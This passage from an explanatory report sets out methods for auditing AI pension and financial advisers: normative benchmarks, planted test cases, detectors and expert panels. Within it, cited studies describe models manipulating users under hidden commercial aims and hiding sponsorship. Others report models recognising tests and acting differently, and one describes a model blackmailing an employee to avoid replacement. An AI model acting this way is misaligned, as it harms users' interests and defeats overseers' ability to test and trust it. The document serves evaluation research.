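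Some of these faults came from how people worded their questions. When the researchers replaced people's messages with a detailed prompt that gave all the relevant figures and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the implied discount factor fell to 0.99 and spending after job loss dropped less, but GPT-5.2 still failed to rebalance portfolios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's when responding to people's own messages. The advice also varied by chance. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so a single answer is a poor guide to how far an adviser departs from a model of good decisions.

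### Separating the question from the answer

GPT-5.2's advice led to about 4.1% ($60,000) less wealth at age 60 when it responded to messages written by women rather than men, mostly because it recommended a smaller share in stocks. The gap could come from what women wrote or from how GPT-5.2 responded to users it inferred were women.

To separate these causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". With the label held fixed, messages written by women lowered the yearly change in the share of savings in diversified stock funds by an estimated 0.96 percentage points compared with messages written by men. With the message held fixed, a female label lowered it by 0.54 points compared with a male label. About two-thirds of the 1.50-point total came from what people wrote and one-third from the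 model's response to the label. A plausible range for the model's part, calculated from the published standard errors, is about a fifth to a half of the total.

The experiment doesn't show that the $60,000 divides in the same proportions, because it measures only how explicit labels affect one year's advice. GPT-5.2 may also respond to subtler signs of gender. The same test found no clear effect of racial labels such as "I am Black", but a name or a dialect might have one.

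Lower stock shares may have suited the women who wrote these messages better if they were more cautious on average. The label effect is harder to defend. GPT-5.2 may have used gender as a crude clue to risk aversion, but it could have asked about risk aversion instead.

The study simulates people who do exactly what GPT-5.2 suggests every year for decades. Choukhmane and colleagues say their results show the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. Real people forget advice, argue with it, or follow only the parts they like. If people usually save less than an adviser tells them to, an excessive savings target might bring them close to the right amount. A randomised trial would have to establish how much of the advice people follow before anyone could say how much the advice harms them.

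### Trusting an adviser too much, or at the wrong times

The portfolio rule scores the decision a saver ends up with. When the adviser contradicts the saver's first opinion, researchers may also want to know how well the saver chose between the two. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a benchmark for this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

Researchers usually say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. If people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet studies have found that such people lose most by accepting the AI's wrong answers, which looks like relying on it too much.

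Guo and colleagues instead compare each person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation. She knows how reliable both answers are in cases like this one, and picks whichever has the better expected payoff. Suppose savers answer 100 questions about pensions, with these results:

| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
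| Always keep the saver's own answer | 60 |
| Always take the AI's answer | 70 |
| Savers' actual choices | 72 |
| Rational choice, taking the AI's answer as often as savers do | 82 |
| Rational choice without that limit | 85 |

The baseline is 70 correct answers, from the better of the two simple policies. Combining the saver's knowledge with the AI's could add at most 15 more, and savers gained two of these. They missed three (20% of the possible gain) because they took the AI's answer too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They missed the other ten (67%) because they trusted the AI on the wrong questions, which is discrimination loss.

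This distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted three experiments they reanalysed. In one, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did accept its answers more often than the benchmark would, but this reduced their performance much less than misjudging which answers to accept. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore not have helped much. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions.

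In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is another reason to ask only a random half of the savers in a trial for an initial choice.

Discrimination loss seems more useful for detecting exploitation, because an adviser that wants to sell Fund B gains most if savers trust it on the questions where it misleads them. Researchers could compare the loss on questions where a commission is at stake with the loss on other questions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a related measure, which is the most that a source of information could improve the decisions people already make. If the adviser's messages could barely improve decisions but change many of them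 anyway, better information probably isn't the reason.

Guo and colleagues' benchmark needs cases with known outcomes. Researchers can create such cases by letting savers invest in a simulated market. Since the researchers set the odds, they know the best decision at the start and don't have to wait thirty years. They should score savers against the best use of the information the savers had, not against how the market happened to turn out. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who brings an umbrella because of a forecast, which isn't a mistake even if the day stays dry.

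This comparison is fair only if participants know enough to find the best decision. In a hypothetical study described by Hullman and colleagues, people use an AI that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. The researchers tell them how accurate the AI is but not how often flights are delayed, so even a perfectly rational participant couldn't work out the best choice. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to justify the claim.

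### Whose standard counts

A saver could accept all of this arithmetic and still say she prefers Fund B. Economists disagree about when, if ever, a researcher may overrule her.

Using a theorist's model as the standard allows the most criticism, because even a decision that someone makes consistently and defends sincerely can be judged a mistake. But the theorist has to supply the goals. In Choukhmane and colleagues' model, retired people who withdraw 4% a year die with too much money. A retiree who wants to leave money to her family might consider that a success. People rarely mentioned inheritance in their messages to GPT-5.2, but that is weak evidence that they didn't care about it.

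*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) derives the standard from the person's own choices. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not affect an outsider's evaluation of it, such as a default, an anchor, or the time of the choice. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices conflict, the theory does not rank the two options.

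Suppose a saver picks Fund A from a leaflet, from a website and after a talk with her sister, but picks Fund B after talking to the chatbot. If all four situations are included, neither fund counts as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the person, and if the chatbot conversation is excluded, Fund A counts as better. But the researchers are trying to find out whether the chatbot manipulated her, so they can't assume it did. They need separate grounds for excluding that conversation, such as evidence that she left it with a false belief about the fee.

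Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky correct a known bias and see what people then choose. In *The Lightbulb Paradox* (2013), they studied whether people buy inefficient lightbulbs because they don't know or don't think about the running costs. They gave people information and measured how the same people's choices changed. Their results suggest that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may make people better off, but that these biases alone don't justify banning inefficient ones. A ban would make people worse off if they still wanted an inefficient bulb after learning what it costs to run.

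The same method would measure in pounds how much a saver loses by following the pension adviser. After talking to the chatbot, a saver might be willing to pay up to £400 a year more for Fund B than for Fund A, but only £100 more once someone has explained the fee and the commission. If Fund B costs £250 a year more, she would buy it before the explanation but not after. Buying it would lose her £150 a year, because she would pay £250 for something she values at £100 when informed. A saver who would still pay £300 more after the explanation loses nothing by choosing Fund B.

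This seems the most useful of these standards for testing advisers, because it allows for differences in what people want and produces a result the same day. But it relies on the explanation correcting the bias and doing nothing else. A saver who feels that the researchers disapprove of Fund B may lower her valuation to please them, and an explanation of fees won't help someone whose mistake is to overestimate the fund's guarantee.

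### How hard it is to learn what people want

Merton's rule requires a number for each saver's risk aversion, and choosing between 2 and 4 changed the loss from £1.50 to £860. The simplest way to estimate risk aversion is to ask savers to describe their attitude to risk. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works.

Their 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. After that they made 13 more choices themselves. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 predict these later choices from different information:

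| Information given to the AI | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices predicted people's decisions as well as the written instructions did. The problem seems to have been the instructions rather than the use of words, since predictions were right 73% of the time when they were based on a description of each person's preferences that Claude wrote from their earlier choices. Participants also couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% let the better-informed version of the AI decide, which is not significantly better than chance.

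An adviser working from 27 words about a person's investments is therefore probably guessing at much of what she wants. Researchers scoring the pension adviser should have savers make a few concrete choices between risky options instead of only asking how cautious they are. Even then, the researchers will be wrong about many people. A standard economic model, with each participant's risk aversion estimated from the 13 choices, predicted 75% of the later ones, no better than Claude. Three-quarters of participants also violated the theory behind Merton's rule at least once. Under that theory, for example, someone who prefers a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one must also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger. Some of these violations may have been careless mistakes, but others may reflect preferences that no single number can describe.

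Ellis and Huang measured success by agreement with people's later choices. If a saver's choices are biased, a method that predicts them perfectly will reproduce the bias. Better elicitation helps fill in a normative model, but it can't determine which of the saver's choices should count.

### Bad advice or a bad model

When advice departs from a normative model, either the advice or the model may be wrong. This is a joint-hypothesis problem, because the comparison tests the adviser and the model's assumptions together.

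For the saver with a risk aversion of 4, holding 75% in stocks seemed to cost £860 a year. But she may also have a secure job, with future wages worth another £100,000 today. If those wages are about as safe as a bond, she already has a large safe asset. The rule then puts 39% of her combined £200,000 in stocks, or about £77,000. That is 77% of her savings, so the advice to hold 75%, which looked harmful, is almost exactly right.

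The same doubt applies to the study of GPT-5.2. For people aged 25 to 45, the chatbot recommended less stock than the life-cycle model did. But Choukhmane and colleagues note that the high stock shares for young people in such models depend on assumptions. If owning stocks has fixed costs, or if wages tend to fall when the stock market does, young people should hold less stock. Agreement with the model is also less reassuring because GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on many of the textbooks that the model comes from.

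Another assumption is that the experiment's participants understood their task. Hullman and colleagues point out that any test for a particular bias also tests whether they did. A saver who thinks she is supposed to pick the fund with the highest past return may be following the instructions as she understood them.

Researchers can reduce the problem by trying a range of assumptions. Even the average excess return on stocks is uncertain. With 18% volatility, a century of data estimates it with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% is compatible with anything from about 1.5% to 8.5%. For a saver with a risk aversion of 4 and no future wages, the best stock share then lies between about 11% and 66%. Advice to hold 75% is too risky for her anywhere in that range, but the yearly loss could be anywhere from 0.05% to 2.6%. Researchers could reasonably report that the advice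 is too risky, but not that it costs her £860. Choukhmane and colleagues were similarly cautious when they compared the advice with people's actual behaviour, relying only on principles that hold across most life-cycle models.

Some choices are mistakes under almost any such assumptions. If Funds A and B hold nearly the same shares and B's annual fee is 1.2 percentage points higher, choosing B costs the saver about 1.2% of the money in the fund each year, however risk-averse the saver is and whatever the market does. After thirty years, a single deposit in B would be worth about 30% less than the same deposit in A.

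Researchers can also check whether the deviations track the operator's gain, since there is no reason to expect a model's errors to favour the operator. Suppose they run the pension adviser twice on the same savers' questions, first with Fund B paying the commission and then with Fund A paying it, and keep the fees and everything else the same. The adviser recommends putting 70% of savings in Fund B when B pays and 40% when A pays. If the normative model gives 10%, the deviations are 60 and 30 points. If the correct figure is 30%, they are 40 and 10. The difference is 30 points in both cases, because the model's error is the same in both runs and cancels out. Researchers still need the model to work out what those 30 points cost savers.

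This works only if the adviser responds to the commission it is told about. If an operator instead trained the chatbot to prefer Fund B, it would recommend B in both runs. Researchers would then have to compare deviations across many funds that pay different commissions. That evidence is weaker, because funds with high commissions often differ in other ways that the model of good decisions may leave out.

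For general-purpose chatbots, researchers could start by recording which products the chatbots name. Choukhmane and colleagues found that Vanguard investment products appeared in 7% of GPT-5.2's answers and iShares products in 3.4%, although fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific fund or share. These rates alone aren't evidence of anything improper. But if one of these companies began paying OpenAI for recommendations, researchers could compare how often its products appeared before and after.

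A deviation can hurt people even if it earns the operator nothing. OpenAI has no obvious reason to want people who lose their jobs to halve their spending, but someone who follows that advice may go without things she needs while leaving her emergency fund unspent.

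## Planting cases with known answers

When advice departs from a model of good decisions, the model may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this doubt by testing the adviser on cases where any sensible model gives the same answer. They place cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among ordinary cases, where nobody knows the answer. They then measure how often the adviser misleads people in the seeded cases and use that rate to estimate how often it does so in the ordinary ones.

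### Fake bombs and fake clients

Airports have long tested their security staff this way. Screeners check X-rays of thousands of bags and hardly ever see a real bomb, so their employers can't use real bombs to measure how often screeners would miss one. Instead, software inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. It records whether the screener reports the threat, then shows a message saying the threat was fictional. If she finds 90 of 100 planted threats, her estimated detection rate is 90%, at least for threats that resemble the planted ones.

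In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), the economists Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to pose as clients of financial advisers and present different investment portfolios as their own. The advisers worked in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some portfolios contained a mistake that benefited the advisers financially, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others went against the advisers' financial interests, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees.

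The advisers encouraged clients who chased returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Mullainathan and colleagues planted some cases where good advice would benefit the advisers and others where it would not, so incompetence alone is an unlikely explanation. But the auditors were only posing as clients, so their visits measured the advice and not how many real clients would have followed it.

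### Thirty wrong turns in 200 cases

To test the pension adviser, researchers first write cases with a settled answer. Dominated choices work well, such as two funds that are identical except for their fees of 0.2% and 1.4% a year. Fund B is the expensive fund in half of the cases, and in the other half the researchers change the chatbot's fee table so that Fund B is the cheap one. Some useful cases have answers that only specialists can settle.

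The researchers then have to hide these cases among a larger number that have no settled answer. They can't plant a false case in a saver's own life, but they can recruit people to choose funds for a series of fictional savers, or work with pension consultants who already use the chatbot for their clients. The seeded cases should match the others in length, style and spelling mistakes, and appear in random order.

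Each participant chooses a fund before consulting the chatbot and again afterwards. Suppose 200 participants, each given one seeded case, choose the right fund at first, and 30 of them then switch to the wrong one. The chatbot has steered 15% of them wrongly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. Researchers should separately count the people who started with the wrong fund and were corrected by the chatbot.

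A group that gets no advice should handle the same cases to provide a baseline. If 4% of that group switched to the wrong fund, the advice would account for only about 11 of the 15 points. This example assumes that none did.

The 15% still includes honest errors. If 26 of the 30 people switched to Fund B and four to Fund A, the errors would favour the operator far more than chance could plausibly explain, because each fund was the wrong answer in half of the cases. If 15 switched each way, that would suggest honest errors rather than a bias towards the operator. Neither result would show that people switched because of a weakness in their reasoning. To test that, researchers can combine seeding with the experiments that keep the facts the same and vary the wording.

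### Carrying the rate over to live cases

Researchers often plant more hard cases than the adviser normally meets, because hard cases produce more failures to study. The overall rate then exaggerates how often the adviser misleads people in ordinary use. Suppose the 200 seeded cases were half easy and half hard:

| Cases | Seeded | Steered wrongly | Share of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 5 (5%) | 80% |
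| Hard | 100 | 25 (25%) | 20% |

To correct for the mix, researchers weight each rate by its share of live traffic:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%

The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 13%. The researchers must sort live and seeded cases by the same rule, using features visible in both, such as the number of funds or whether the saver mentions fees. They must also assume that live cases labelled hard resemble seeded cases labelled hard. If people were misled in 50% of hard live cases, the correct figure would be 14%.

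Researchers can also run a detector on the live conversations, such as a language model that reads each transcript and flags it if the adviser seems to have misled the saver. Suppose it flags 12% of them. Some of those flags will be false alarms, and the detector will miss some misleading conversations, but researchers can estimate how often each error happens by running it on the seeded cases. Suppose that it flags 80% of the misleading seeded cases (a sensitivity of 0.80) and leaves 95% of the sound ones unflagged (a specificity of 0.95).

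If r is the true rate of misleading conversations, the detector will flag 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) of all conversations. Setting this equal to 0.12 and solving for r gives

r = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 9.3%

In 1,000 conversations, the adviser would mislead about 93 savers. The detector would catch 75 of them and raise 45 false alarms, for a total of 120 flags.

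When misleading conversations are rare, small errors in the specificity greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the researchers calculated 0.95 from only 100 sound conversations, of which the detector passed 95. The true specificity could be from about 0.89 to 0.98, and the corrected rate from about 1% to 13%. They would need many more sound conversations before they could rely on the 9.3% estimate. The 9% from reweighting isn't independent confirmation, because both methods assume that seeded cases resemble live ones, and both could be wrong if that assumption fails.

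### Hidden aims in financial and emotional advice

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which they fixed the best option in advance. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and an earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), describes the method in detail. Each of 233 participants considered three scenarios about purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario described a person's situation and offered four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

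All three advisers ran on GPT-4o. The first was neutral. The researchers gave the second a hidden aim, written as a score of 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and zero for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

The table gives the odds that a participant rated the hidden target above the best option, relative to the neutral adviser:

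| Adviser | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 |

The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reported these odds ratios as people choosing worse options "five to eight times more often", which overstates the change in frequency. If 20% of people preferred the target after neutral advice, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 57%, which is less than three times as often. The effect was still large. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) puts the largest shift at 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional problems. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, the researchers detected little additional effect from explicit tactics.

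Participants' opinions of the advisers would have been little help in detecting the one with a hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to it called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Some participants did mention, without being asked, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

How strongly the results are evidence of exploitation depends on how clear the right answers were. One shopping option exceeded the person's stated budget and another did so over time through subscription fees, so both were wrong by the person's own standards. A third option was a product that did not exist. Participants could suspect this only from signs such as scarce reviews, so someone who missed those signs may have been deceived without reasoning badly.

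The best response is less clear in the emotional scenarios. Sabour and colleagues chose active coping as the best response to problems such as a quarrel with a friend, because research links it to better wellbeing, and counted venting as harmful. But a particular person might need to vent first. The financial results are therefore stronger evidence that people made choices against their own interests.

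The advisers had access to participants' personality profiles, the choices were hypothetical, and the control group received neutral advice rather than none. That group also made some harmful shifts, possibly because of biases in GPT-4o. More importantly, the researchers told two of the advisers to mislead people, so the results don't show how often deployed advisers do.

### Sponsored flights and payday loans

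In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested whether models will take up a commercial aim. They had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company. The system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model, suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The model then had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. The software picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular brand could not explain the result.

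Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Rewording the instruction did not significantly change the overall results. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

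In a second test, users asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to say it was sponsored in about 65% of cases on average and hid its price in about 21%. Wu and colleagues detected no false statement about either flight. They used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply concealed something, and correcting these rates for its errors would require knowing its sensitivity and specificity.

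The most alarming result involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote a well-known lender when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lender at most 1% of the time. The other nine models tested did so in more than 60% of their answers. The right answer is less certain than with the flights, since an expensive loan may occasionally be better than an eviction. But the instruction didn't require the models to mention the lender, and Claude 4.5 Opus's results show that a model doesn't have to treat it as a requirement.

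These rates would need reweighting before anyone applied them to real customers. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so the overall rate depends on who uses the service. The wording of the request matters even more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the study on twelve models and looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective short prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two from OpenAI. Seeded cases that all use the same wording could therefore give a rate that is far too high or far too low.

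### Good answers that people failed to use

The flight study had no human participants, so it measured only what models recommend. Combining its results with a separate experiment on people could be misleading, even if that experiment measured the effect of AI advice, as when Salvi and colleagues found that persuasive chat raised the share of sponsored books people chose. Suppose auditors find that the pension adviser recommends the wrong fund in 25% of cases, and a trial finds that 60% of people follow such a recommendation. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 15%.

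Multiplying the rate of bad advice by the average rate at which people follow advice gives the share of people misled only if the adviser is equally likely to give anyone bad advice. Suppose half of savers always follow advice and the other half follow it 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. If the adviser gives bad advice to half of the savers who always follow it and to no one else, 25% of savers get bad advice. All of them follow it, so the adviser misleads 25% of savers, not the 15% you get by multiplying 25% by 60%.

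A medical trial from Oxford shows that tests of a model alone can be poor predictors of what happens when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 British adults scenarios describing someone with symptoms. Doctors had agreed beforehand on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home.

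| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models in the trial did no better than the control group, partly because they left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Simulated patients did not reproduce these failures. The failures were not exploitation, since there was no reason for the models to push people towards a wrong answer. A high error rate on seeded cases can therefore come from a conversation that went badly.

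PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report, gives further results from the experiments in which wrong AI suggestions made people less willing to say "I don't know". The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. With wrong advice, people gave a third as many correct answers and were more than twice as confident. Such questions are easy to score, but they are a poor guide to decisions about pensions, because a person who can't remember a shirt's colour has little knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

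### Why settled cases are probably too easy

A case often has a settled answer because the right choice is obvious once someone lays out the facts. An adviser has much more room to mislead when several answers are defensible. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, which had no known answers, expert analysts usually took whichever side their agent argued for. The rate measured on planted cases may therefore greatly understate how often advice misleads people in the decisions where it matters most.

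Researchers can't check this directly without the missing answers, but they can calculate how much it could change the overall rate. Suppose 30% of the pension adviser's live cases have no settled answer, and the 9% estimate holds for the rest. If the adviser misled nobody in the open cases, the overall rate would be about 6%. If it misled everyone in them, the rate would be about 36%. If it misled 25%, as in the hard seeded cases, the rate would be about 14%. Even that could be too low, because the adviser misled more people in hard cases than in easy ones (25% compared with 5%), and the open cases may be harder still.

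Old cases offer a partial check. Researchers could take decisions that were open ten years ago, such as a choice between two drugs that a later trial compared, and give participants only what people knew at the time. But a model may have learned the outcome in training. Old cases also tend to involve questions that research could settle, which leaves out decisions that depend on what a person values.

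### When the model recognises a test

A chatbot that can tell a seeded case from a real one may behave better on the seeded one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

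Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The study did not randomise whether the model treated the situation as real, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Blackmail is also very different from recommending an expensive fund. But if the pension adviser recognised 40% of the seeded cases and gave perfect advice in all of them, its overall failure rate of 15% would mean a 25% failure rate in the cases it did not recognise.

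Researchers can check for differences between seeded and live cases better than they can check whether settled cases are easier. They can make seeded cases by changing one fact in a real conversation, such as a fee, instead of inventing a whole saver. They can ask a separate model to tell the seeded cases from the live ones, and rewrite any it identifies. They can also compare behavior that can be measured without a known answer, such as how often the chatbot names Fund B or mentions its commission, in seeded cases and in closely similar live ones. A large difference would be a warning. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the chatbot could still behave differently in ways that nobody measured.

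### Users who notice, and the ethics of false cases

People change their behaviour too. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among overlapping objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A pension consultant who meets bad advice in half of her cases will probably start to check everything, so her measured failure rate will be lower than it is in ordinary work.

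Planting fewer cases makes them harder to spot but slows the study. If one case in 50 is planted, a team of consultants has to handle 10,000 cases to complete 200 planted ones. When the study ends, researchers can ask the consultants which cases they thought were planted, then compare failure rates on the planted cases they suspected and the ones they didn't. Researchers should not ask earlier, because that would prompt the consultants to look for planted cases.

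In live services, false cases can hurt people. A planted patient takes up a doctor's time, and a planted test result in a real patient's record could lead to unnecessary treatment. Planted misinformation about a real saver's fund could cost her money before anyone corrects it. Airport software limits this danger by revealing the fictional bomb as soon as the screener responds. A pension firm could similarly stop a planted case before any money moves, and tell its consultants in advance that some of the coming year's cases will be false, but not which ones. Auditing a chatbot with invented customers is easier to justify than auditing a human adviser, because it doesn't take up an adviser's time.

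Protecting participants can also weaken the estimate. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, which was a reasonable precaution because the advisers were designed to mislead. But ill people also ask chatbots for advice and may be easier to mislead, and reweighting the results can't give a failure rate for a group that wasn't in the study.

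## Asking experts to judge the advice or the decision

Planted cases test the adviser only on questions with a settled answer. For other questions, researchers can use adjudication, in which experts follow a fixed procedure to judge a decision or a conversation. Pension experts could judge whether Fund B was a reasonable choice for a particular saver, or whether the chatbot treated her fairly before she chose it. Experts make mistakes too, so researchers can't treat their verdicts as ground truth and also have to estimate how often they are wrong.

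### A fixed procedure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Kenyan clinics that used a fairly typical procedure. Six family physicians decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, using criteria the researchers had set in advance. Two physicians separately read a standard summary of each reported event, which left out whether the clinician had used AI. If they disagreed, they discussed the case, and if they still disagreed, a third physician decided.

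Researchers could adapt this for the pension adviser. Each expert would get a file with a saver's age, income, savings and aims, the terms of both funds, and her choice. The files of advised and unadvised savers should look alike. Experts who judge the conversation would see that a saver had an adviser, but they don't need to know whether it was an AI, which version she used, or who paid for it.

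The experts then record their ratings before they talk to one another. In ordinary practice, someone giving a second opinion often knows the first, which makes agreement less informative. Researchers should also keep the original ratings after any discussion, because a confident expert may talk a colleague out of a correct view.

Experts can sometimes guess the source of advice even when it is hidden, so researchers should check whether hiding it worked. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), Nigerian physicians compared two care plans for each patient, one written before feedback from a language model and one written after. The physicians guessed which was which somewhat better than chance, and they gave higher ratings to plans they believed were AI-assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

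Physicians also tended to be harsher on whichever plan they read first. Because of a software error, they initially always read the unassisted plan first, which would have biased the ratings in the AI's favor. Abaluck and colleagues left those visits out of their analysis of the ratings.

### When 90% agreement means little

Suppose two experts read the same 100 conversations and decide whether the chatbot misled the saver:

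| | Expert 2: misled | Expert 2: not misled |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: misled | 2 | 5 |
| Expert 1: not misled | 5 | 88 |

They agree on 90 conversations. But each expert says "misled" only 7% of the time, so two people giving verdicts at random at that rate would agree 0.07² + 0.93² = 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

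A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure makes sense because the experts agreed on only two of the 12 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common misleading conversations are. Suppose two experts each catch 80% of misleading conversations and clear 95% of fair ones, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.58 if half of the conversations are misleading and 0.33 if 5% are, though the experts are equally good in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of the experts' judgments along with kappa.

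Physicians often disagree about AI answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether answers in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, met written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgments were favourable, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is a little under 0.4.

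Unusually harsh or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. More specific criteria may not reduce disagreement much either, since the choice of criterion explained less than 7% of its variation. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of 525 cases described in *InclusionMed* (2026), would be a good test of this because physicians wrote criteria for each case.

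### What a panel adds

If experts make independent errors, a majority vote removes many of them. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With five such experts, it is right about 94% of the time. But if all the experts make the same errors, the vote stays at 80% however many experts are added.

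Experts on a real panel probably share some of their errors but not all. Suppose every expert misjudges the same 10% of conversations and they err independently on the rest, so that each is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three experts is then right 87% of the time, and no panel can exceed 90%.

Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time are unanimous in only 52% of cases. If they share all their errors, they are always unanimous and have a perfect kappa, although they are still wrong in 20% of cases.

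A panel can be less accurate than its individual members. If each specialist has a 40% chance of recognising a sales technique and judges independently, a majority of a three-person panel will recognise it only 35% of the time.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Latent-class models treat the correct verdict as a hidden variable and estimate how accurate experts are from their pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each expert's error rates as if those answers were right, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the experts who seem more accurate. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

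A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose each expert has the same accuracy p on misleading and fair conversations, and let s = 2p − 1. If two experts' errors are independent and they agree in a share a of cases, then 2a − 1 = s₁s₂. Three experts form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. For the first expert,

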